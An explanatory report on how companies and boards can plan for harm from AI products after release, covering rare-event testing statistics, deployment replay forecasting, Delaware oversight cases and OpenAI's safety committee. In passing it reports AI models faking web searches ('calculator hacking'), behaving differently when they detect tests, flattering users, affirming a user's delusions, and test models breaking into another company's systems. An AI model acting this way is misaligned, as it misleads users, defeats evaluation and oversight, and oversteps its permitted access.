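# Planning for harm from AI products after release: board oversight, monitoring, correction and rollback

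## What harm after release means, and why testing misses some of it

An AI product can cause harm that nobody saw during testing. Some of that harm comes from deliberate abuse, some from faults in the product, and some from ordinary use by people it suits badly. Planning for such harm means deciding before release what to watch for and what to change if harm appears.

Release, also called deployment, is the point at which people outside the company can use a product. The developer is the company that builds the AI model or product and can change it. A customer is a business that buys the AI and uses it or builds it into its own product. EU law calls a customer that uses the system a "deployer". The user is the person who operates the product. A third party is someone harmed by a product they did not use, such as a woman depicted in a fake nude picture made by a stranger. Enabled harm is harm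 that the product made possible, easier to cause, or worse, regardless of who intended it. This definition is deliberately broad and does not assign blame.

A board of directors oversees a company and appoints its chief executive. Managers run the company. They build, test and release the product, watch how people use it, and change it when something goes wrong.

One invented example is a tutoring chatbot with 2 million weekly users and 10 million weekly conversations. A school that buys it is a customer, a pupil who types into it is a user, and a classmate whom that pupil bullies with its help is a third party. The chatbot currently retains nothing between conversations, but the next update will add memory of what it has learned about each pupil.

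### Kinds of harm

Deliberate misuse occurs when someone uses a product to help them cause harm intentionally. Around New Year 2026, reports spread that people were using Grok, a chatbot available on the social network X, to undress people in photographs and to make sexualised images of children. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from one week and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly. Many of the people harmed in such cases are third parties, who never agreed to any terms of use and may not know that the picture exists. The British regulator Ofcom opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) on 12 January. As of October, the investigation was still open, without a finding on whether X had broken the law.

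In a malfunction, the product does something that its developer did not want and its user did not ask for. For instance, OpenAI's model GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) calls this fault "calculator hacking". A user could wrongly believe that an answer came from a source. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) separates safeguards against malfunction from safeguards against misuse. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not protect an honest user from a false answer.

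Harm through ordinary use is harder to attribute to the product. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event and then slept about five hours in six nights. He talked to ChatGPT through much of that week. It gave him some sensible advice (sleep, don't quit your job without a plan), but it also affirmed his "spiritual awakening", played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic a hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug, citing the chatbot's advice. By his own account, he had used AI reliably at home and at work for years and had come to trust it, which is a clear example of over-reliance. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of the episode and call any contribution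 from the chatbot speculative.

Slow harm is visible only across many people. Leaded petrol is the standard example, because no single drive did anything a doctor could have noticed. The evidence for chatbots is thinner. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, a Danish team searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose illness chatbot use seemed to have made worse. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* adds that the search first found 126 patients whose notes mentioned chatbots, and that worsened delusions were the most common harm, with 11 cases. A single psychiatrist might have seen one such patient, or none. The study does not prove that chatbots caused the decline, and part of the rise in notes mentioning chatbots is probably due to doctors learning to ask about them.

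Public records of AI incidents often miss this last kind of harm. Most draw on news reports, so they over-represent sudden, dramatic events and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. If the tutoring chatbot did pupils' thinking for them and a million children learned slightly less algebra, there would be no single event for newspapers to report.

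### The arithmetic of rare events

If the developer of the tutoring chatbot runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no failures, the product may still be unsafe, because some failures could be too rare to appear in the tests.

If each conversation fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the approximate upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. For the chatbot, which had no failures in 10,000 test conversations, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. At 10 million conversations a week, that test result is compatible with up to about 3,000 failures a week.

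Now suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000. The chance that 10,000 tests show at least one case is 1 − (0.99999)^10,000, or about 9.5%. More than nine times in ten, the developer sees no cases in testing, releases the product, and then gets about 100 cases every week.

| True failure rate | Chance that 10,000 tests show at least one | Cases per week after release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
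| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10 |

Running more tests helps, but slowly. A developer needs about 300,000 test conversations to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 100,000. To bring the upper limit down to one case a week, the developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure, as many as all the product's users have in three weeks.

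The rule also applies to groups within the test, but the upper limit is higher because each group has fewer conversations. If only 500 of the 10,000 test conversations imitate a pupil in distress, the upper limit for distressed pupils is 3 in 500, or 0.6%. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have recognised a failure on seeing it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to methods in medicine, lists two questions for anyone who reports zero events: how thorough was the search, and how many people did it cover, for how long?

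Whether 100 cases a week are tolerable depends on how serious each case is, which this arithmetic doesn't measure. Wrong dates in history homework would be a nuisance at that rate, but replies that encourage a child to self-harm would be an emergency.

### What more tests would not fix

A larger test is more likely to catch rare events, but a test of any size would miss other harms because it differs in kind from real use.

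One such difference is the setting. Models can often tell a test from real work, and may behave differently when they do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 which transcripts were tests, it identified 98.9% to 100% of those from standard evaluations and wrongly flagged about 5% of real conversations. The clues were often crude, such as questions in exam format. Testers also differ from users. A tester paid to imitate a confused user is rested and stops when the workday ends. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, though Shah and Morrin, who cite the figure, caution that it comes from an automated method. The same share of the tutoring chatbot's users would be 1,400 people a week. Its users may well be different, and the figure counts people who are unwell for any reason, but it gives a rough idea of who uses a popular product.

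Features also interact with each other and with things the developer did not build. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that raises the number of requests users may send per hour after a long period of safe operation. Although the model itself has not changed, programs that outsiders had built on it, previously too slow to be useful, start to work, and some of their owners use them for political sabotage. In the tutoring chatbot, warm encouragement and memory might each pass every test separately, but together they could produce a tutor that reminds a pupil each evening that they feel stupid at school and happy with the chatbot.

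That example is also a change made after release, and such changes may not go through the same checks as the original product. O'Brien and colleagues warn that small updates may reach the public without a new risk assessment. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew because the model flattered its users, changed a product already in wide use. Regulators have begun to ask about this. One question in the Grok inquiry, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), is whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes.

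Finally, some effects take months or years to appear, so a two-week test cannot show them. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that, of 52 new cancer drugs given accelerated approval by the US regulator between 2011 and 2020, 36 later needed a safety action such as a new warning, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. The regulator had approved these drugs early, on thinner evidence than usual. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites earlier research that puts the share at about a third for new medicines in general approved from 2001 to 2010. Drug makers run controlled trials on patients before they sell anything, so an AI developer that tests for a few weeks on invented conversations has little reason to expect a better record.

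### Forecasting what the tests did not show

Researchers have tried to narrow the gap by getting more information from small tests and by making tests more like real use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) took the first route in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. An ordinary test records whether a query produced a bad answer. But a model's answers vary between attempts, and a query that produces a refusal now might produce dangerous instructions once in ten thousand attempts. Jones and colleagues call that chance the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. Most queries score close to zero, and much of the danger comes from the few that score highest.

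The method measures how fast those top scores climb as the test grows, such as how much worse the worst query in a thousand is than the worst in a hundred. Jones and colleagues convert each query's elicitation probability, *p*, to the score −log(−log *p*). Among the most dangerous queries, this score rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

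Researchers used 900 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical curve. This difference matters because underestimates are the errors that can get people hurt. Forecasts of the chance that a specified harmful answer would appear at least once in the whole release were less accurate, missing by a factor of about 20 on average when based on 1,000 queries.

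The method extends a test's results to more queries of the same kind, so it assumes that real queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same source and say they did not study what happens when the two differ. Real queries can differ after release because attackers adapt to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it.

OpenAI's approach tests a new model on real conversations. Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers graded live conversations the same way to see how well the earlier results had predicted the model's behaviour.

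In 13 cases, the real rate of some forbidden kind of content rose or fell by a factor of 1.5 or more between models. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual set of deliberately hard prompts did so in 7. The replayed conversations also looked like real ones to GPT-5.2, which classified about 5% of them as tests, the same share as for live traffic. The researchers later found that a replay would have exposed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released.

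Forecasts of how often each fault would occur were weaker. For GPT-5.4, the replay was more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model in only 11 of the 20 categories, though it did better where rates had changed a lot. Its worst error was again on calculator hacking, where it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the replay software and the live product, which engineers can reduce. Still, a developer that planned for 100 cases a week and underestimated by the same factor of 21 would face 2,100.

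Replaying past conversations has two limits. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not turn up in a replay of one million. A replay is also a poor test of new features. The tutoring chatbot's past conversations all began with no memory of earlier ones, so even replaying all of them would teach the developer almost nothing about how well the new version uses memory, the one thing it is about to change.

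### Collingridge's dilemma

Better forecasts reduce the number of surprises but do not eliminate them. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him on this point: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know the harm, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and change is slow and expensive.

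His example was the car. In 1908 almost anything about its design was open to change, but nobody could have predicted smog or the harm from leaded petrol. Decades later the harm was obvious, but whole cities depended on the car.

Collingridge doubted that better prediction would solve the problem. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. With such decisions, people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake costs little and is soon fixed. For a product, this means engineers have to treat the ability to change it as a feature and build it in while that is still easy.

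Croy objects that the ability to correct a technology costs money, and that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. Someone in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have priced the equipment to monitor it either. If developers cannot predict harm at all, they cannot budget sensibly for correcting it. Croy concludes that prediction comes in degrees, and that a developer usually knows enough to say where the ability to correct is worth paying for. This seems right, and it means developers can use forecasts to decide where to spend on correction, which is a more modest aim than proving a product safe.

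Outcomes since 1980 have also been better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, counts clean-air rules and civil aviation among the successes. Societies have done well when the way a technology caused harm was already familiar, even if the technology was new, and when they could build precautions into equipment and routines. They have done worse with new kinds of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to the technology, and with capabilities that are broad and loosely defined. A general-purpose chatbot has all three of these features. But it is easier to correct than a car when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because the developer can change it for every user in an afternoon. The developer loses this advantage if it publishes the model's files for anyone to download.

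An AI product becomes harder to correct as people come to rely on it. In the week before the memory update, the tutoring chatbot's developer can easily give memory its own off switch, keep the old version working, and write contracts that warn schools that features may disappear at short notice. O'Brien and colleagues recommend settling that last point with customers in advance. A year later, teachers will have planned lessons around what the chatbot remembers, and pupils will have a year of history in it they do not want to lose. If memory has no off switch by then, the developer will have to build one during an emergency or take the whole tutor away from 2 million people to stop one feature.

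## What a board must oversee, and what it can stop

Managers will decide whether the tutoring chatbot's memory gets its own off switch, and they will normally be the ones who use it. Directors have a legal duty to oversee the company, which governs what they must try to find out. They may or may not have a practical way to stop a product, and they cannot act on a harm they have not heard about. Boeing's directors had the power to replace their chief executive in 2018, when one of the company's new aircraft crashed. They accepted his assurances that the model was safe, and a second one crashed five months later.

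### The duty to oversee

Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, so Delaware's courts decide what their directors owe them. The modern duty of oversight is named after Caremark, a health-care company whose shareholders sued its directors for failing to notice payments that led to criminal indictments. In 1963 the state's supreme court had ruled that directors need not run a "corporate system of espionage" unless something gives them cause for suspicion. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, read that decision narrowly and held that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for gathering and reporting information, so that managers and the board can judge whether the company is obeying the law. The board decides how detailed the system should be.

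Directors can breach this duty by failing to set up any reporting system, or by having one and consciously ignoring what it reports. Lawyers use the term "red flag" for a warning that directors must not ignore.

In both cases the shareholder must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough, although in Delaware company law that term means something close to recklessness. Allen's reasons for this high standard were that judges and juries are badly placed to second-guess business decisions, and that capable people are more willing to join boards if an honest mistake cannot ruin them. He called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, and thought the case against Caremark's directors extremely weak.

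If the tutoring company's directors read a monthly report on pupils in distress and decide for poor reasons to wait another month, they have probably still met their duty. Directors who never arranged for such a report are at greater legal risk, even if their product has done less harm.

These cases are derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf over the company's loss, and any money recovered goes to the company. The shareholder must usually first show that the directors cannot fairly decide whether the company should sue, for instance because most of them would probably be liable. The three rulings below all deal with that early stage, so they rest on shareholders' allegations and company documents, and no trial has tested the facts. If a chatbot harmed a child, the family would need a different kind of lawsuit. The duty of oversight protects users only indirectly,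 by giving directors a reason to ask about them.

### Ice cream and aircraft

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made ice cream and little else. In 2015 listeria, a dangerous bacterium, spread from its factories into its products, and three people died. The company recalled everything it sold, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its staff. Managers had seen signs of trouble for years. Inspectors reported condensation dripping into cartons in 2009, and tests found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. None of this appears in the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings. In September 2014 the directors heard that an outside hygiene audit had gone well.

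A lower court dismissed the shareholder's claim, reasoning that Blue Bell had safety controls and that the shareholder was really complaining about how well they worked. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) explained that the controls belonged to the managers and that the board had no system of its own for overseeing food safety. The board had no food safety committee, no rule requiring managers to report to it on the subject and no regular time to discuss it at meetings.

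The directors argued that Blue Bell had to follow federal and state food rules and that inspectors visited often. Strine replied that obeying those rules showed what managers did, not whether the board tried to stay informed. The directors also said that managers briefed them on operations, but managers do that at every company. Blue Bell depended on selling ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical" and the board had to make some effort to oversee it.

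Boeing had similar gaps. Its 737 MAX carried new software that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, let the shareholders' claims against the directors go ahead. None of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety. After the first crash the board held an optional call, and its audit committee discussed the subject during parts of five-minute slots, mostly on supply and legal questions. In February 2019 the directors decided to delay their own investigation. An internal analysis had found that it would be catastrophic for a pilot to take more than ten seconds to respond to the software, but nobody seems to have told the board. The chief executive wrote to directors when he chose to, and blamed the airline's crew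 and repair shops.

Bad faith is hard to prove because people rarely write down that they are neglecting their duty, but one director in this case came close. In a March 2019 email, Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole meeting to quality and recalled that board meetings at Medtronic, a medical device maker, had begun with product safety, before finances. Zurn took such emails as confirmation that the directors knew what they should have had in place. She also accepted that the first crash was a red flag the board had ignored, so the shareholders could pursue both kinds of claim.

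Boeing's case settled for $237.5 million, paid to the company, along with changes to the board. Boeing created an aerospace safety committee, promised that at least three directors would have relevant expertise, and separated the jobs of chief executive and chair.

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Workers had not put back four bolts they had removed to reach faulty rivets. Eight people suffered minor injuries (Yim, Cohen and Weiden, 2026, *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*). Shareholders sued again, and on 13 August 2026 the same judge dismissed the case.

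By then the board worked very differently. Zurn (2026) recounts in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that the safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, that safety came up at every board meeting, and that the company aimed to tell directors of significant incidents within 24 hours where practicable. The shareholders could hardly claim that no reporting system existed, so they argued that the reports were red flags and gave 95 pages of examples. Zurn objected that this argument would turn good practice into evidence of disloyalty.

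### When a report becomes a red flag

Under the 2026 ruling, a warning counts as a red flag only if it reaches the directors and shows so clearly that the company is breaking the law or heading for disaster that the need to act is obvious. It must also imply misconduct "sufficiently similar" to what later went wrong, so that ignoring it led to the harm. Boeing's directors had read about debris left inside aircraft, unapproved parts, poor control of tools and retaliation against people who did safety checks for the regulator. The shareholders had not alleged that any of these contributed to the blowout, so none was a red flag for it.

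Other warnings were more closely related to the actual failure. The workers who took out the bolts did not record it. The shareholders pointed to reports of formal actions by the aviation regulator against Boeing, which they said concerned its records of removed parts, but they had not shown that the directors knew what those actions were about. Directors had also read, year after year, that workers were wrongly certifying steps as complete. According to the 2023 report, efforts to fix this had not yet produced "meaningful improvement". Since managers were working on the problem, Zurn found no sign that the board had to step in.

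This gives directors an incentive to prefer vague reports, which may protect them in court better than specific ones. But a board that deliberately kept its reports vague would risk the other kind of claim, that it never honestly tried to inform itself.

With AI, whether one incident counts as a warning of another depends heavily on how broadly a court describes them. Suppose that in March the tutoring company's directors read that the chatbot told a pupil to stop using an asthma inhaler. In June another pupil self-harms after weeks of evening conversations in which the chatbot, using its new memory, kept bringing up the pupil's feelings of worthlessness. A court could describe both incidents broadly, as harm to a vulnerable child, or it could separate the false medical answer from the emotional harm that built up through memory. The Boeing ruling suggests that a court would choose the narrower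 description. A general-purpose chatbot can go wrong in so many ways that few early warnings will closely resemble the harm that eventually leads to a lawsuit.

At least one Delaware judge has taken a broader view. Yim and colleagues contrast the ruling with a 2025 decision about Regions Bank, in which Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick accepted that several warnings could together amount to a red flag even if none did alone. That claim went ahead because the directors had allegedly let an unlawful practice continue for a year and a half while the bank planned how to replace the revenue. An AI company that knowingly kept an unlawful feature running to keep subscribers would resemble Regions Bank more than Boeing.

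Law firms that advise companies have mostly found the Boeing ruling reassuring. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), whose firm represented Boeing and its directors, conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that courts will not second-guess good-faith judgements about risk. Wachtell Lipton calls a well-documented effort a "bulwark" against liability (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision*, 2026). Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) adds that it helped Boeing that its records listed each risk along with its diagnosis, the person responsible for it and the response.

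Such records are good evidence that directors were paying attention, but much weaker evidence that a product is safe. Boeing's board had them, yet the regulator's audit after the blowout still found 97 alleged rule violations by Boeing and its supplier.

### Is AI safety like food safety?

None of these cases involved AI. The argument for extending them runs by analogy with Blue Bell:

1. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up reporting on the company's central safety and legal risks.
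2. A risk is central if the company cannot thrive unless customers trust it on that point, as people must trust that ice cream is safe to eat.
3. A company that lives by selling an AI model cannot thrive unless customers trust that the model is safe.
4. Its directors must therefore make a good-faith effort to receive regular reports on the model's safety.

The duty to set up reporting comes from Strine's opinion, and the Boeing rulings applied it. Strine called food safety central partly because Blue Bell had only one product. That reasoning fits the tutoring company better than Google or Microsoft, for which AI is one business among many. But Boeing had four divisions, and the claims against its directors still survived in 2021.

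The premise about trust is weaker for AI products than for food. People poisoned by bad ice cream stop buying it, but an AI image tool can hurt third parties while its customers remain satisfied, and customers may not notice slow harm for years. A company can therefore prosper for a long time on a harmful product. Its directors would still have reason to worry about lawsuits and bans, because these could cost the company a great deal and derivative suits concern losses to the company.

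A bigger difficulty is that food and aircraft makers work under detailed safety rules, and the duty of oversight applies mainly to breaches of law. Allen described it as liability for losses from breaking legal standards. In 2026, Zurn separated legal risk, where a company either complies or does not, from business risk, where there is seldom one right answer and judges defer to directors. The ruling quotes a 2022 opinion stating that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. Yet a lot of harm from AI may be lawful. For example, a developer whose chatbot leaves pupils slightly worse at algebra has probably broken no rule.

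This objection narrows the argument but does not defeat it. According to Strine, directors must monitor a company's operations and finances as well as its legal compliance. Zurn's definition of a red flag also covers signs that a company is "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", whether or not it has broken the law. So directors of an AI company who received no safety reports would be taking a real legal risk. But if they received reports of lawful harm and did little about it, they would probably not be liable, however poor their judgment. The objection does not apply where a statute forbids the harm, as with sexual images of children, and new AI laws are forbidding more kinds of harm.

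Shareholders have begun suing directors over AI, so far mainly over alleged breaches of law. On 30 June 2026 a shareholder sued 14 directors and officers of Microsoft, according to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about insurance for directors and officers. The shareholder alleges that they let the company infringe copyright in developing its AI and misled investors, partly about problems with Copilot. The suit claims that the board received regular reports and approved the main decisions, so it does not depend on a lack of reporting. Adobe's board faced a similar suit in April. Another shareholder has accused the board of Alphabet, Google's parent, of ignoring signs that the company was unlawfully training models on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.

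These suits concern how companies trained their AI and what they told the public about it, not what the products did to users. Harm to users could lead to suits against directors indirectly. The D&O Diary also describes a suit against the board of Uber, the ride-hailing company, for allowing practices that led to extensive litigation over sexual harassment and assault. The victims sued the company, and a shareholder then blamed the directors for the resulting losses. The same could happen to the directors of an AI company if enough users sue it.

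### The power to stop a release

Directors who know about a danger still need a way to stop the product. Allen's examples of decisions that legally need a board's approval were mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. They did not include product releases. A board can still instruct managers or replace the chief executive, but if it wants a regular say in releases, it has to reserve that right for itself.

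OpenAI's board oversees safety through its Safety and Security Committee. In September 2024 the company made this an independent committee of the board and appointed Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, to chair it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee that year. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee and the full board can delay a release until the company has dealt with their concerns. The committee also receives reports of monitoring after release.

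The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted the change on conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report by members of two advocacy groups, lists these conditions. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees safety in developing and deploying models. It can require the company to reduce risks, including by halting a release. Its chair may not join the company's board but can observe its meetings. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

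That last condition goes further than anything in the Caremark cases. An ordinary director who ignores a danger is liable for the company's resulting losses. OpenAI's directors are supposed to disregard shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions, although outsiders can rarely tell what a director considered when voting.

The committee has used its power. In November 2025, Kolter cited confidentiality and would not say whether it had ever held up a release, the Associated Press journalist Matt O'Brien reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025). In May 2026, Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said that its requests for more information had also held up other releases, and that nobody at the company had resisted. The public has few details about when or why the committee intervened,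 so it is hard to tell whether the interventions reflected serious disputes or routine caution.

The critics mainly question whether the committee can judge independently. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff, although the nonprofit has hired staff to make grants. Kolter is the only nonprofit director who does not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to have at least one more such director by late October 2026, but had not named anyone by September. The two directors who joined in July serve on both boards and run companies that are OpenAI customers. The critics also ask whether managers told the committee about earlier warning signs before OpenAI models under test broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

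Much of this case rests on what OpenAI has not published. A committee can have staff without announcing them, and managers may have kept it well informed. But some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own people. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. It is sensible for the corporation to do the safety research, but as an account of oversight this is less satisfying, because it leaves the committee dependent on information from the people it is meant to oversee, much as Boeing's directors once depended on their chief executive. OpenAI has also said the committee will oversee its investigation of the July incident. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire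 staff, but ten months later he signed the critical report.

### Products already released

The committee's best-documented power is over unreleased products. OpenAI's 2024 statement gave the committee authority to delay a release and a right to reports on monitoring after release, but did not mention withdrawing a product. The agreements with the attorneys general are worded more broadly: "deployment" could include continuing to supply a model, and "mitigations" could include switching off a feature. They also provide for a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. But OpenAI has not published that contract or explained how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell how far the right extends.

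A right of approval is awkward to use on a released product because it applies only when the company proposes to do something. If the company leaves a harmful feature running, the committee has nothing to refuse. The power to require mitigations would fill that gap if it covers released products. If it doesn't, the committee would have to persuade the company's directors to act, or the nonprofit would have to take the slow and drastic step of removing them.

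Leaders brief the committee on "major model releases", but OpenAI's 2024 statement did not say whether these include updates to models already in use, such as the GPT-4o update that flattered users. Kolter says the committee's concerns include AI's effects on people's mental health, but the committee may never see smaller updates.

The tutoring company would face the same questions if it copied the 2024 arrangement exactly. Its committee could delay the memory update until it was satisfied with the tests. But if the update harmed pupils after release, the committee could delay only the next version, which might well contain the fix. Stopping the harm would require someone with the authority to turn memory off for 2 million people, and the committee's founding document would not specify who had that authority.

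## How a board can discuss the ways a product could enable harm

Before the tutoring company releases the update, its board could meet to decide who may turn memory off. A useful discussion of harm ends in decisions like this, recorded in a harm list. The list is a table that gives each foreseen harm a sign to watch for, a threshold, a planned correction and an owner. The threshold is the strength of evidence, fixed in advance, at which the owner must act. A correction is any change the company makes to a released product, or to who may use it, to reduce harm. The owner is one named person with the authority to make that change.

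A briefing does not produce this, and many boards may have gone no further than briefings. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025) reports a survey of 211 directors of public companies by the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body. More than 62% said their boards set aside agenda time for AI, but only 21% said their boards had checked where their companies were using it. These figures are about AI inside the company, so they do not show how many boards discuss harm to the people who use its products. Holly Gregory, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, advises directors to learn how their customers use AI. For an AI developer, that has to include how customers use its own product.

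### Preparing the meeting

About a week before the meeting, managers should send directors a briefing of a few pages. For the memory update, it would cover what the chatbot will store, roughly how many of its users are young children, and which complaints the company has already received. Test results should include the number of conversations they are based on. The briefing should list every correction the company could make and how many hours each would take. The safety staff should also state their strongest objection in their own words.

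If all of this comes from people who want to release the product, the people being overseen set the terms of their own oversight, which Sandlin and colleagues call "circular governance". One remedy is to have somebody outside the product team ask the questions. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, wrote separate interview questions for each group with a stake in an AI system, from company leaders and developers to users and affected communities. They tried their method on a document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing tool, and interviewed six experts about the method. They found early signs that it is usable and identifies real problems, but they did not test whether it reduces harm.

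Safety staff should attend, and their managers should leave the room for part of the meeting. Otherwise directors may depend on what senior managers choose to tell them, as Boeing's directors once did. The tutoring company should also invite outsiders, such as a clinician who treats adolescents, a child-protection specialist and two teachers from schools that buy the product.

Outsiders can recognise harms that staff would not see as harms. *DisaBench* (2026), a method for finding harm to disabled people in the answers of AI models, came out of five workshops with more than 100 disabled people. Its list of harms includes answers that pity the user, offer unrequested health advice or tell someone to hide a disability. A tester who checked only for accuracy would have passed many of these answers, and some hurt even users who already knew not to trust the model.

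Reading what people post online is cheaper than running workshops, but it reaches fewer kinds of people. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) gathers harms from Reddit comments, and warns that the site's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. A nine-year-old who uses the tutoring chatbot, for example, probably doesn't post there.

Expertise in AI does not settle how bad a harm would be, so directors who know little about AI can still help judge the ways a product could enable harm. For *Farsight* (2024), seven researchers with experience in responsible AI rated 989 possible harms of AI products, with three raters for each harm. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.14 on how likely the harms were and 0.09 on how severe. A clinician would be a better guide to severity, and a director can ask how long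 it takes to switch off a feature without knowing how the model works. But a board without technical experience may not notice when a manager gives an evasive technical answer, so at least one director should have built or run software.

### Getting people to disagree

People often keep their doubts to themselves even when asked for them. At a 2022 workshop, the psychologist Gary Klein gave his audience time to read the agenda and then asked for comments on the plan. Nobody spoke, which turned out to be part of his lesson. McDermott (2023), writing for the research organisation MITRE, admits that she had noticed oddities in the order of events but explained them away.

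A chair can make it harder for people to stay silent by having everyone write down their concerns alone before anyone speaks, then asking each person in turn to read one out. Klein has the project manager read first, which shows that admitting a weakness is acceptable. In a boardroom, the chief executive should probably go last, because directors and staff may otherwise shorten their own lists to match the chief executive's.

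The board should hold this discussion before a release, after a major change and after a serious incident. A change is major if it makes the existing list of harms out of date, as a new feature or younger users would. Sandlin and colleagues suggest that boards may need reports on AI every month or even every two weeks. That is reasonable for reports, but few boards could hold a full discussion that often without it becoming a formality. The discussion before a release has to happen early enough for the board to delay the release. If it takes place the day before launch, directors will feel they have to approve the launch.

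### The premortem

In a premortem, people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the usual procedure. The leader briefs the team on the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person spends a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of, especially reasons they would normally think impolite to mention. They read these out one at a time until the leader has recorded them all. The project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

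In one such session, a team member who had said nothing at a long kick-off meeting pointed out that the project's software would take hours to run on military planners' laptops. It turned out that the developers had already written a faster method but had been reluctant to mention it.

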